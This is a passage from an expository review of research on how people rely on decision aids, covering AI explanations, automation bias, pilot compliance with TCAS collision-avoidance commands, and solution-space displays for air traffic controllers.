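Researchers outside aviation have done more to test whether explanations improve decisions. In early experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their score, and always agreeing would have improved it most.

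Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave an argument for an answer to a logic question.

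People working with the AI did better than either did alone, with or without explanations. But explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Also explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve the results.

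Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations increased the share of correct decisions about whether to follow the AI by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined judgement, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate judgement for each type of data. There was no measurable fall in how often people overrode bad advice. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced gamers who received explanations from a software teammate scored slightly lower than those who did not and improved somewhat faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

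People may also use an explanation differently from the evidence behind it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying more on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. This is a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have looked for the evidence. However, some participants took faulty logic in an explanation as a warning that the advice was unreliable.

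### The case for explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Explanations often fail, on this theory, because many of them instead describe how the AI reached the answer, for example by listing the most influential factors. An AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer or a poor reason for a right one. In the second case, the person may reject good advice, and will have to solve the problem from scratch anyway.

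Their main example is a maze. An AI classifies the maze as solvable, and a person would have to search the whole maze to be sure. If the AI also draws a path, the person can follow it and check that it crosses no walls. This check can only confirm the AI's answer, because a path that hits a wall does not prove that there is no other way through.

An AI's answer can also be harder to verify than it looks. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing a path to its chosen exit shows that people can reach that exit, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

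Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well without the explanations. But Fok and Weld made these judgments when the results were already known, and the tasks also differed in many other ways. A fairer test would use one task and vary only how easily the explanation let people verify the answer.

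An explanation can pass this test without being a true account of how the AI works. The path through the maze is just as useful if the AI found it by some method nobody understands. But a designer who wants to find faults in the AI, or predict how it will behave in new situations, needs a true account.

A person who can check an AI's answers may also still be bad at the task. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can recognise every right answer from an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Alone, one person is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Using the AI's right answers and solving the rest themselves, they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent.

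People who cannot check an answer can still use the aid's record to decide sensibly whether to accept it. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome, which makes it a mistake to accept any advice that turns out to be wrong, and judging it by its strategy, which makes accepting advice correct if the aid could be expected to do better than the person. A good strategy depends on knowing when the aid does well, and people can learn this only if they find out whether its advice was right.

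### What the reviews of experiments found

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of experiments. The 2024 analysis covered 370 results from 74 studies, mostly of AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this.

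The new version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers do not report that explanations helped people with AI beat the better of the two. Explanations could have raised scores by persuading people to agree with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparisons cannot establish causes. They excluded simple rule-based aids, so the results may not apply to many conflict-resolution programs.

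A lack of feedback may explain some of the earlier failures. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI team performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the team performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is based on 24 results and the true figure could be zero or below. No study had varied only the feedback.

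If feedback does matter, controllers are at a disadvantage because they can watch the aircraft pass after accepting an advisory but never see what a refused advisory would have done. A simulator could show them both outcomes, but if an aid fails only once in a thousand advisories, it would still take them a long time to learn when it fails.

### What would help a controller check a turn?

The table applies Fok and Weld's argument to the 15-degree turn for A, showing what an aid might display when it proposes the turn. Nobody has tested these explanations with controllers.

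| What the controller wants to know | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this turn safe? | A's new path, with its closest distance to each nearby aircraft | A list of the factors that most influenced the aid |
| Why not turn 10 degrees? | The 10-degree path, passing 3 miles from C | A statement that 15 degrees scored highest |
| Why move A and not B? | The best turn for each, with the extra distance and the number of instructions | A statement that moving A is more efficient |
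| Are the data current? | The age of the wind forecast and A's predicted position in one minute | A confidence score |

The question in the first row resembles the maze with the path drawn in, because the controller can check whether the one proposed solution works. The questions in the second and third rows resemble the three exits, because the controller has to see what would happen otherwise. MAHALO's text gave the intended separation, which helps with the first question but not the others. A controller who learns that the aid is aiming for 10.5 miles still doesn't know whether there is a good reason for that distance. This may be why the text revealed disagreements without settling them.

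The last row concerns errors in the information used to check a recommendation. A person checking a path through the maze can see the walls, but a controller checking a turn relies partly on distances that the aid has calculated. If the aid has the wrong wind or rate of climb, it may wrongly show a safe distance between aircraft, and a clear explanation will make the error more convincing. The controller can compare a predicted position with the radar a minute later, before the aircraft are close.

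## When do people follow a recommendation nobody has explained?

Airliners' collision avoidance systems are the strongest counterexample to the idea that operators reject advice they cannot understand. The system orders the pilot to climb, descend or level off without giving a reason, and the pilot must obey. A controller who doubts an aid's prediction can compare it with the radar a minute later, but a pilot on course for a collision may have only half a minute before the aircraft meet.

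### How the system chooses a command

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of air traffic control by exchanging signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the system treats another aircraft as a threat if it is close, or soon will be, in both distance and height. The time threshold for a command ranges from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at cruising height.

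TCAS then predicts what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended at 1,500 feet a minute, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where possible. Finally, it chooses the mildest command that achieves a target gap of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. It repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command.

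Suppose an airliner is level at 33,000 feet and, after an earlier error, another aircraft is level 200 feet above it. They are 35 seconds from their closest point of approach. A pilot who reacts after five seconds can move about 710 feet up or down in the time left. Climbing would put the airliner about 510 feet above the other aircraft, and descending would put it about 910 feet below. The target gap at this height is 600 feet, so TCAS orders a descent. Each further second of delay reduces the gap by 25 feet. A pilot who took fifteen seconds to react, the time Westin's controllers had to answer, would pass about 660 feet below the other aircraft.

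The pilot hears the command and sees which vertical speeds to seek and avoid, but not the calculation behind them. A small display shows nearby traffic, but an aircraft's bearing on it can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, and it does not show where that aircraft's pilot intends to go. EUROCONTROL warns pilots not to choose their own manoeuvres based on this display.

The reasons are even harder to recover in a newer system, ACAS Xa, which the European Union (2025) now allows as an alternative to TCAS II. Its designers used a model of how aircraft are likely to move to calculate a large table of costs in advance. In simplified form, the cost of giving command a in situation s is:

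Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate penalty, which is very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert. The sum covers every situation s′ that could come next, weighted by its probability P, on the assumption that the system will choose the command with the lowest expected penalty from then on. In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the situation and looks up the command with the lowest expected penalty. An engineer could show a pilot the numbers, but no simple rule produced them.

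### Überlingen and the rule of priority

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller was working two screens with faulty telephones and some warning systems switched off without his knowledge, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

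The collision is weak evidence that pilots distrust machines. The Tupolev's crew received two instructions, neither fully explained, and had already started to act on one when the other came. The rules were also unclear about which to follow. The German investigators found them incomplete and partly contradictory, and according to Code7700, the International Civil Aviation Organization had left the matter to individual governments.

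The rules now give TCAS priority. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over, and they are not responsible for its separation from other aircraft in the meantime. A pilot therefore does not have to decide whether to believe TCAS or the controller, or justify the choice of direction afterwards.

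Pilots receive general reasons for obeying the system, but not reasons for each command. FlightGlobal reported two general reasons from a safety notice. A controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the airborne system, and a pilot who looks outside may see the wrong aircraft. Pilots can learn these reasons on the ground, where reading them doesn't delay their response to a command.

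The rule did not eliminate the problem. The journalist David Learmount describes a later incident in which a Boeing 767 crew ignored their system's order to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed, while an Airbus A319 was climbing on the orders of its own system. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

### How often do pilots obey?

The best public measurements come from a year of European radar recordings. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial TCAS commands that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict standard, pilots were following only 38 per cent of the commands the researchers could assess after eight seconds. For commands that lasted at least twelve seconds, the figure at twelve seconds was 55 per cent.

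The strict standard is too harsh on some pilots. A pilot climbing at 2,500 feet a minute when TCAS orders a level-off will still be climbing at about 1,050 feet a minute eight seconds later, even after reacting exactly as the designers expect. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore also used a standard that allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. The table shows the results after eight seconds.

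| Command | Cases | Followed | Followed weakly | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 624 | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Pilots moved in the ordered direction about 90 per cent of the time, counting weak and excessive responses. But they did not detectably respond, or did the opposite, after about 27 per cent of orders to climb or descend. An order to level off often matches what the pilot was about to do, because TCAS typically gives it to aircraft that are quickly approaching their assigned level. Pilots therefore complied best when the command was closest to their own plan, much as MUFASA's controllers did.

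Pilots in level flight responded least, making no detectable response to 24 of 38 orders to climb or descend. The study did not investigate why. A common explanation is that pilots ignore orders when they can see the other aircraft, which is easier at low altitude, but Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude.

In 1998 a National Research Council panel reported that pilots ignored or incorrectly followed 30 to 50 per cent of commands. It considered mistrust caused by false and unnecessary alerts the most critical problem. It also cited a simulator study by Pritchett and Hansman, who attributed many refusals during parallel approaches to pilots judging danger by distance, while the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, calculated it from the time until the aircraft would meet. Aircraft half a mile apart may look dangerously close to a pilot even if they are not converging,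 while aircraft five miles apart may meet in 20 seconds.

Training seems to help more than showing pilots additional information. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a simulator study in which a training programme was effective but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Pilots complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs, although on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time a command lasted. The two figures differ so much because a single late response can keep an otherwise compliant run from counting as full compliance.

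Some pilots may have had little practice with the harder commands. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covers commands to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Airbus instead lets the autopilot fly the command while the crew monitors it. By September 2021, 31 per cent of its A320 family had this function enabled.

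### Why pilots should obey a command they cannot check

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems agree on opposite directions. Each pilot's choice is then safe only in combination with the other's. Suppose each pilot obeys with probability c and otherwise does the reverse. The aircraft go in opposite directions only if both pilots obey or both do the reverse, which has a probability of:

c² + (1 − c)²

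When two aircraft are converging, TCAS may tell one pilot to climb and the other to descend. If both pilots always obey, the chance that the aircraft move in opposite directions is 100 per cent. If each pilot independently obeys 90 per cent of the time and otherwise goes the other way, it falls to 82 per cent, and if each decides by coin toss, to 50 per cent. A pilot who expects the other to obey should therefore obey too, even if they slightly prefer the other direction. A controller's well-meant instruction can interfere with this coordination. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes a controller who told one of two converging aircraft to descend, seconds before TCAS ordered the other to descend.

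Coordination is only part of the case for obeying commands. In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, both aircraft received commands in 172 of 1,084 encounters. In the others, the case depends on whether the system is more likely to be right than a pilot with a few seconds to decide. The system plausibly is, since the pilot has a crude display and may misidentify traffic seen through the window.

Both arguments are weaker for a controller handling an en-route conflict. The controller instructs both aircraft, so there is no second decision maker to coordinate with. The controller also often has several minutes to check the recommendation, and a rule of immediate obedience would prevent the use of that time.

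### The flight-planning experiment

A pilot planning a route has more time than one responding to a TCAS alert, but an early recommendation can still do harm. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which bad weather blocked their planned route. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

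Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version. The simplest let pilots sketch routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. The second also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all the same features but displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared. Every pilot could see the weather and sketch alternatives.

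In the first problem, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route. In each group that could get suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, just north of the storm. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own chose that route, while six chose one further from the storm. All these routes were reasonable. Sketching required pilots to choose each leg in turn, so they zoomed in and saw how close one leg came to the forecast storm. This led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's route on the national map and thought it looked fine.

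Suggestions helped pilots in the second problem. The southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten pilots with only the sketching tool went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of them had not looked at the wind map. All ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion went north.

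Layton and colleagues designed the third problem so that the computer would give bad advice. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered across the area. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, even though the storms could grow and close the gap. A western route was better, despite some turbulence.

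| Route chosen in the third problem | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Another route | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Some of the pilots who took the bad advice had considered other routes first. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out at least two different kinds of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched routes. Several found the western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence on its last third. They then returned to the eastern route without examining its weather as critically. One pilot chose the eastern route but said afterwards that he would prefer the western one.

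This resembles satisficing, or taking the first option that seems good enough, with an unfortunate search order, because pilots consider the displayed route first and return to it when an alternative fails. One pilot who saw no suggestion chose the same eastern route by picking each leg separately and never comparing the whole route with a western one. The suggestion may therefore have made an already common mistake more likely.

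The difference in the third problem is too small to be conclusive. If the version of the program had no effect, a gap at least as large as four against one would still appear about three times in ten with groups of this size. The evidence that suggestions changed how pilots searched is stronger, because the differences in the first two problems were statistically significant. In the fourth problem, seven pilots with automatic suggestions took the computer's route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could also be due to chance.

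Removing the suggestions would have had drawbacks too. In the third problem, one pilot who had to sketch everything flew around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the better western route required.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and weighing it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a controller accepts a mistaken recommendation to turn aircraft B right. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a controller might watch only aircraft A and B because the aid highlighted them, and miss a conflict between two other aircraft.

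Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, while students without it did so 97 per cent of the time. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

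Accepting a wrong recommendation and missing a conflict for which the aid gave no recommendation may need different remedies. A better explanation might help an operator notice that a recommendation is wrong, but it cannot help when there is no recommendation to explain. The operator then has to keep scanning the traffic to find the conflict. Acceptance rates also leave out these errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

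### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested errors of commission more directly than air traffic researchers have, because they can give doctors wrong advice about recorded or invented patients without harming anyone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were correct, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases.

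The physicians scored 84.9 per cent with the correct recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from errors in the recommendations.

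In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations did not significantly reduce the drop caused by the biased model.

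Experienced people are somewhat less likely to follow a wrong recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard categories of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
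|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but even they were wrong more often than right. Each group had few radiologists, and the suggestions were probably wrong more often than a working AI product's would be. Frequent errors could make the experiment misleading in either direction. They give people more chances to become suspicious, whereas people may miss a rare error after months of good advice.

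### Aversion and appreciation

People also sometimes reject an algorithm's advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with payment depending on accuracy. The tasks included predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and their results were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it make smaller errors than the person.

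Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a person weighs 160 pounds, receives advice that the answer is 180 and settles on 170, they have moved halfway toward the advice and so given it a weight of 0.5. In one experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed the same advice came from other people.

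The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments appeared after people saw an algorithm make errors. Logg's participants could also move partway towards the algorithm's estimate, whereas Dietvorst's had to choose one forecaster over the other. A conflict resolution advisory with only accept and reject buttons is closer to Dietvorst's choice. In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

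### What makes people comply or refuse?

People are more likely to reject a recommendation when they already have an answer of their own. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This may explain some of the difference between the NASA controllers, who often wanted a different manoeuvre, and the five Swedish controllers, who accepted almost every recommendation early in each scenario.

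Asking operators to commit to an answer first is therefore not always an improvement. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and this step lowers acceptance by 10 percentage points for good and bad advice alike. In 1,000 advisories, the operator refuses five more bad ones but also 95 more good ones. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a bad advisory does more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a good one. That may be true if accepting a bad advisory could cause a collision and refusing a good one causes a delay of only a few seconds.

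Time pressure does not have a consistent effect. Westin's controllers accepted more advice when they were busy, while some of the FAA's controllers found their aid's menus less useful at busy times. People short of time probably favour whichever response takes the least work. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

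Expertise tends to make people rely less on advice, but this helps only when they can judge the advice themselves. Experienced radiologists, who can look for signs of cancer in the image, resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts could not yet check the advice against what happened. They gave it less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. An air traffic controller can check on the screen whether a recommended turn clears the traffic, but is closer to the forecasters' position when the aid predicts traffic 15 minutes ahead.

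Errors reduce compliance most when people can see them and blame the system. False alarms are easy to notice because the pilot or controller sees that nothing happened. The benefit of a good command is harder to see, since a pilot who obeys TCAS never learns how close the other aircraft would otherwise have come. People may therefore trust a system less than its record justifies. They may also trust it too much when its wrong advice causes no visible accident. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, for example, may not hear about it for months, if ever.

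A rule that operators must follow a recommendation can increase compliance without improving their judgement. Such a rule makes sense when the system is much more reliable than the operator in the time available, and when others depend on the operator to comply. It also needs training and enforcement, as the radar data from Europe show.

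## What can a decision aid show instead of a single answer?

A pilot who receives a collision avoidance command has seconds to act, but a controller often has several minutes to deal with a conflict. With that much time, an aid can list several resolutions, mark every safe heading, test a turn the controller has in mind, or show nothing until the controller makes a mistake. All of these leave more of the decision to the controller than a single recommendation does, so they may take longer.

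### Ranked lists

Flynn and Kauppinen (2003) describe in *CORA* how Eurocontrol's resolution assistant, also called CORA, produced a list of possible paths for the controller. For each kind of change, such as a left turn, a climb or a lower speed, the program looked for the smallest change that would work and that the aircraft could fly. From that minimum it built a set of possible paths, all of which eventually rejoined the original route. It then scored each path on a quality index and showed the controller the best path of each kind.

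The designers considered scoring paths on extra distance, the closest approach to other aircraft, the number of instructions, the need to coordinate with other controllers and the number of conflicts solved at once. Flynn and Kauppinen thought the weights on these measures still needed improvement. Bad weights do less harm in a list than in a single recommendation, because the controller can choose a lower-ranked item. Showing the best path of each kind also keeps the list from filling with nearly identical turns.

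EUROCONTROL's *CORA Conflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) describes a trial in which ten European controllers, with an average of almost 19 years' experience, compared three versions of the aid.

| Version | What the controller saw | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| User-driven | Five resolutions, which the system calculated when asked | 3 of 10 |
| Collaborative | A sign that resolutions were ready, and five of them on request | 7 of 10 |
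| Automatic | The best resolution only, which the system carried out unless the controller rejected it | 0 of 10 |

Nobody preferred the automatic version, but the controllers may have objected more to its acting without their consent than to its giving a single answer. A fairer comparison would have included a version that proposed one resolution and waited for approval. The controllers' ratings of their cooperation with the system did not differ significantly between the versions. They were watching prearranged traffic they could not influence, and EUROCONTROL suggests they may not have been able to tell the versions apart. EUROCONTROL also lists political motives among the controllers and bias among the experimenters as possible reasons for the preferences.

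Timing had a clearer effect on the cooperation ratings, which differed significantly when the researchers tested the aid 5, 10 and 15 minutes before a conflict. The controllers preferred 10 or 15 minutes, when they would still be planning.

Controllers in CORA's trials spent a long time searching the list and doubted some of the options. The earlier model of checking time shows how this could cancel the list's benefit. Suppose a controller needs 10 seconds to check an option and 50 seconds to solve the conflict alone, and finds any given option acceptable half the time. With one recommendation, the average time is 10 + 0.5 × 50, or 35 seconds. With five options, a controller who stops at the first acceptable one needs about 21 seconds on average, but one who checks all five before choosing needs about 52 seconds, slightly more than the 50 needed without the aid.

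This example assumes that whether one option is acceptable doesn't depend on whether the others are. In practice, one wrong wind forecast could make all five unacceptable.

### How conflicting velocities become a no-go region

A solution-space display marks the actions that would cause a conflict and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. It relies on the same relative motion as the closest point of approach. Take aircraft A and B again, 58.7 miles apart on crossing courses, and suppose the controller selects A. The program can find the unsafe velocities in five steps:

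1. Draw a circle around B with a radius of 5 miles, the minimum separation.
2. Draw the two lines from A that just touch the circle. Each makes an angle of arcsin(5/58.7), or about 4.9 degrees, with the line from A to B. Together they form a narrow wedge.
3. Subtract B's velocity from A's to find how A moves relative to B. If the result points inside the wedge, A will enter the circle. At present it points 2.07 degrees away from B, so the aircraft are in conflict.
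4. Add B's velocity to every velocity in the wedge. This slides the wedge across the diagram without changing its shape, and turns relative velocities into headings and speeds that a controller can give to a pilot.
5. Remove any speeds that A cannot fly. The part of the wedge that remains is the no-go region.

At A's present speed, this region covers every heading from 5.6 degrees left of A's course to 13.9 degrees right. If A slows by 10 per cent, the limits move to about 13 degrees left and 9 degrees right, so a 10-degree left turn that was safe at the present speed would cause a conflict. Each additional aircraft adds a wedge, and A's velocity must lie outside all of them.

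The Solution Space Diagram draws these regions around the selected aircraft. In *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, Borst, Westin and Hilburn reduced it for an early trial to a ring of headings at the aircraft's current speed. Headings that would lead to a loss of separation within 5 minutes were red, and those that would do so in 5 to 20 minutes were yellow. A's present heading would be red, because it would lead to a loss of separation in 4.8 minutes.

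### Three ways to draw the same constraint

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares the Solution Space Diagram with two other displays. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver, a Eurocontrol tool, marks unsafe places on the map instead of unsafe velocities. On A's present track, the no-go zone would run from 1.7 miles before the crossing point to 4.7 miles past it. The controller changes the aircraft's heading or speed until its path avoids the zone. Kim's *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* describes a separate chart in the tool, which plots each conflict by how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be.

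The Travel Space Representation is for rerouting. The controller places one extra waypoint, a position the aircraft flies to before heading back to its planned route, and the display marks the positions that would cause a conflict. It also limits the delay. If the aircraft is at P, its destination is E and its speed is v, a waypoint W adds no more than T minutes when:

|PW| + |WE| ≤ |PE| + vT

The bars stand for distances. The allowed waypoints fill an ellipse because the limit caps the total distance from A through the waypoint to the destination. If the destination is 100 miles ahead and the detour can add at most one minute, or 8 miles, of flight, the waypoint can be up to about 20 miles to the side of the route.

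These displays suit different decisions. The Solution Space Diagram helps a controller who wants to give a heading now, but it does not show when the aircraft should turn back. The Travel Space Representation includes the return, which makes it easier to see how much the whole detour adds to the flight.

### What happened when people used them

Borst and colleagues first tested the ring of headings with three retired controllers and two aerospace students who already knew the concept. The controllers lost separation in half of their scenarios, while the students never did. The controllers were generally sceptical of the display's accuracy and usefulness, and the researchers suspect they relied on their own judgement instead. But the controllers had a lower-resolution screen, which made distances harder to judge, and the simulator ran at four times normal speed. With five participants and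 so many differences, the trial provides little evidence about whether the display works.

A display can also change which solutions people choose. Westin found that trainees used speed changes, alone or combined with turns, more often when the display showed safe speeds as well as safe headings. This makes it harder to match an aid to a controller's habits, since some of them may come from the display the controller was using when researchers recorded those habits.

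Kim left the Solution Space Diagram out of an experiment on monitoring automation because participants would have needed too much training to read it, although he thought it could have helped them assess the automation's actions. He also notes that researchers have used the diagram to help controllers find faults in automated advice. If an aid wrongly proposed turning A 10 degrees right, for example, the controller would see the line for the new heading inside the no-go region. The diagram would not show the error if it used the same wrong data as the aid.

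In March 2024, Eurocontrol's centre at Maastricht, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, began using a display of this kind, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD). LORD draws on research at TU Delft, which reports that the centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but left controllers to find solutions unaided (TU Delft, 2024). LORD shows the safe and unsafe actions, and controllers can customise it. Its adoption is good evidence that a working centre found the idea practical, but not that controllers' decisions improved. To test that, researchers would need to compare separation, distance flown and workload before and after LORD was introduced.

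### The cost of choosing freely

A controller using a solution-space display can still choose a safe but inefficient action. For example, the display marks both a 6-degree left turn and a 20-degree right turn for aircraft A as safe because both lie outside the no-go region, but the right turn is a much longer detour. Zou and colleagues conclude that such displays help controllers but do not necessarily make traffic more efficient. The Travel Space Representation is also limited because a route with only one extra waypoint may be inefficient or impossible when several aircraft are in the way.

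Zou and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches the solution space for a better route. It divides the sector into a grid and finds which squares the aircraft can reach in a straight line without a conflict. It then repeats the process from those squares, exploring the most promising routes first. A route can have up to five waypoints, with no turn sharper than 60 degrees and no more than five minutes of delay.

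The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated Maastricht sector with 2 to 20 aircraft, all at the same level. Using zones like those of the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, the algorithm found a conflict-free route for 98.5 per cent of aircraft, and its faster version took an average of 3.7 milliseconds. A more exact method of finding conflicts raised the success rate to 99.7 per cent but took longer. When the researchers allowed only one waypoint, the success rate fell markedly in heavy traffic.

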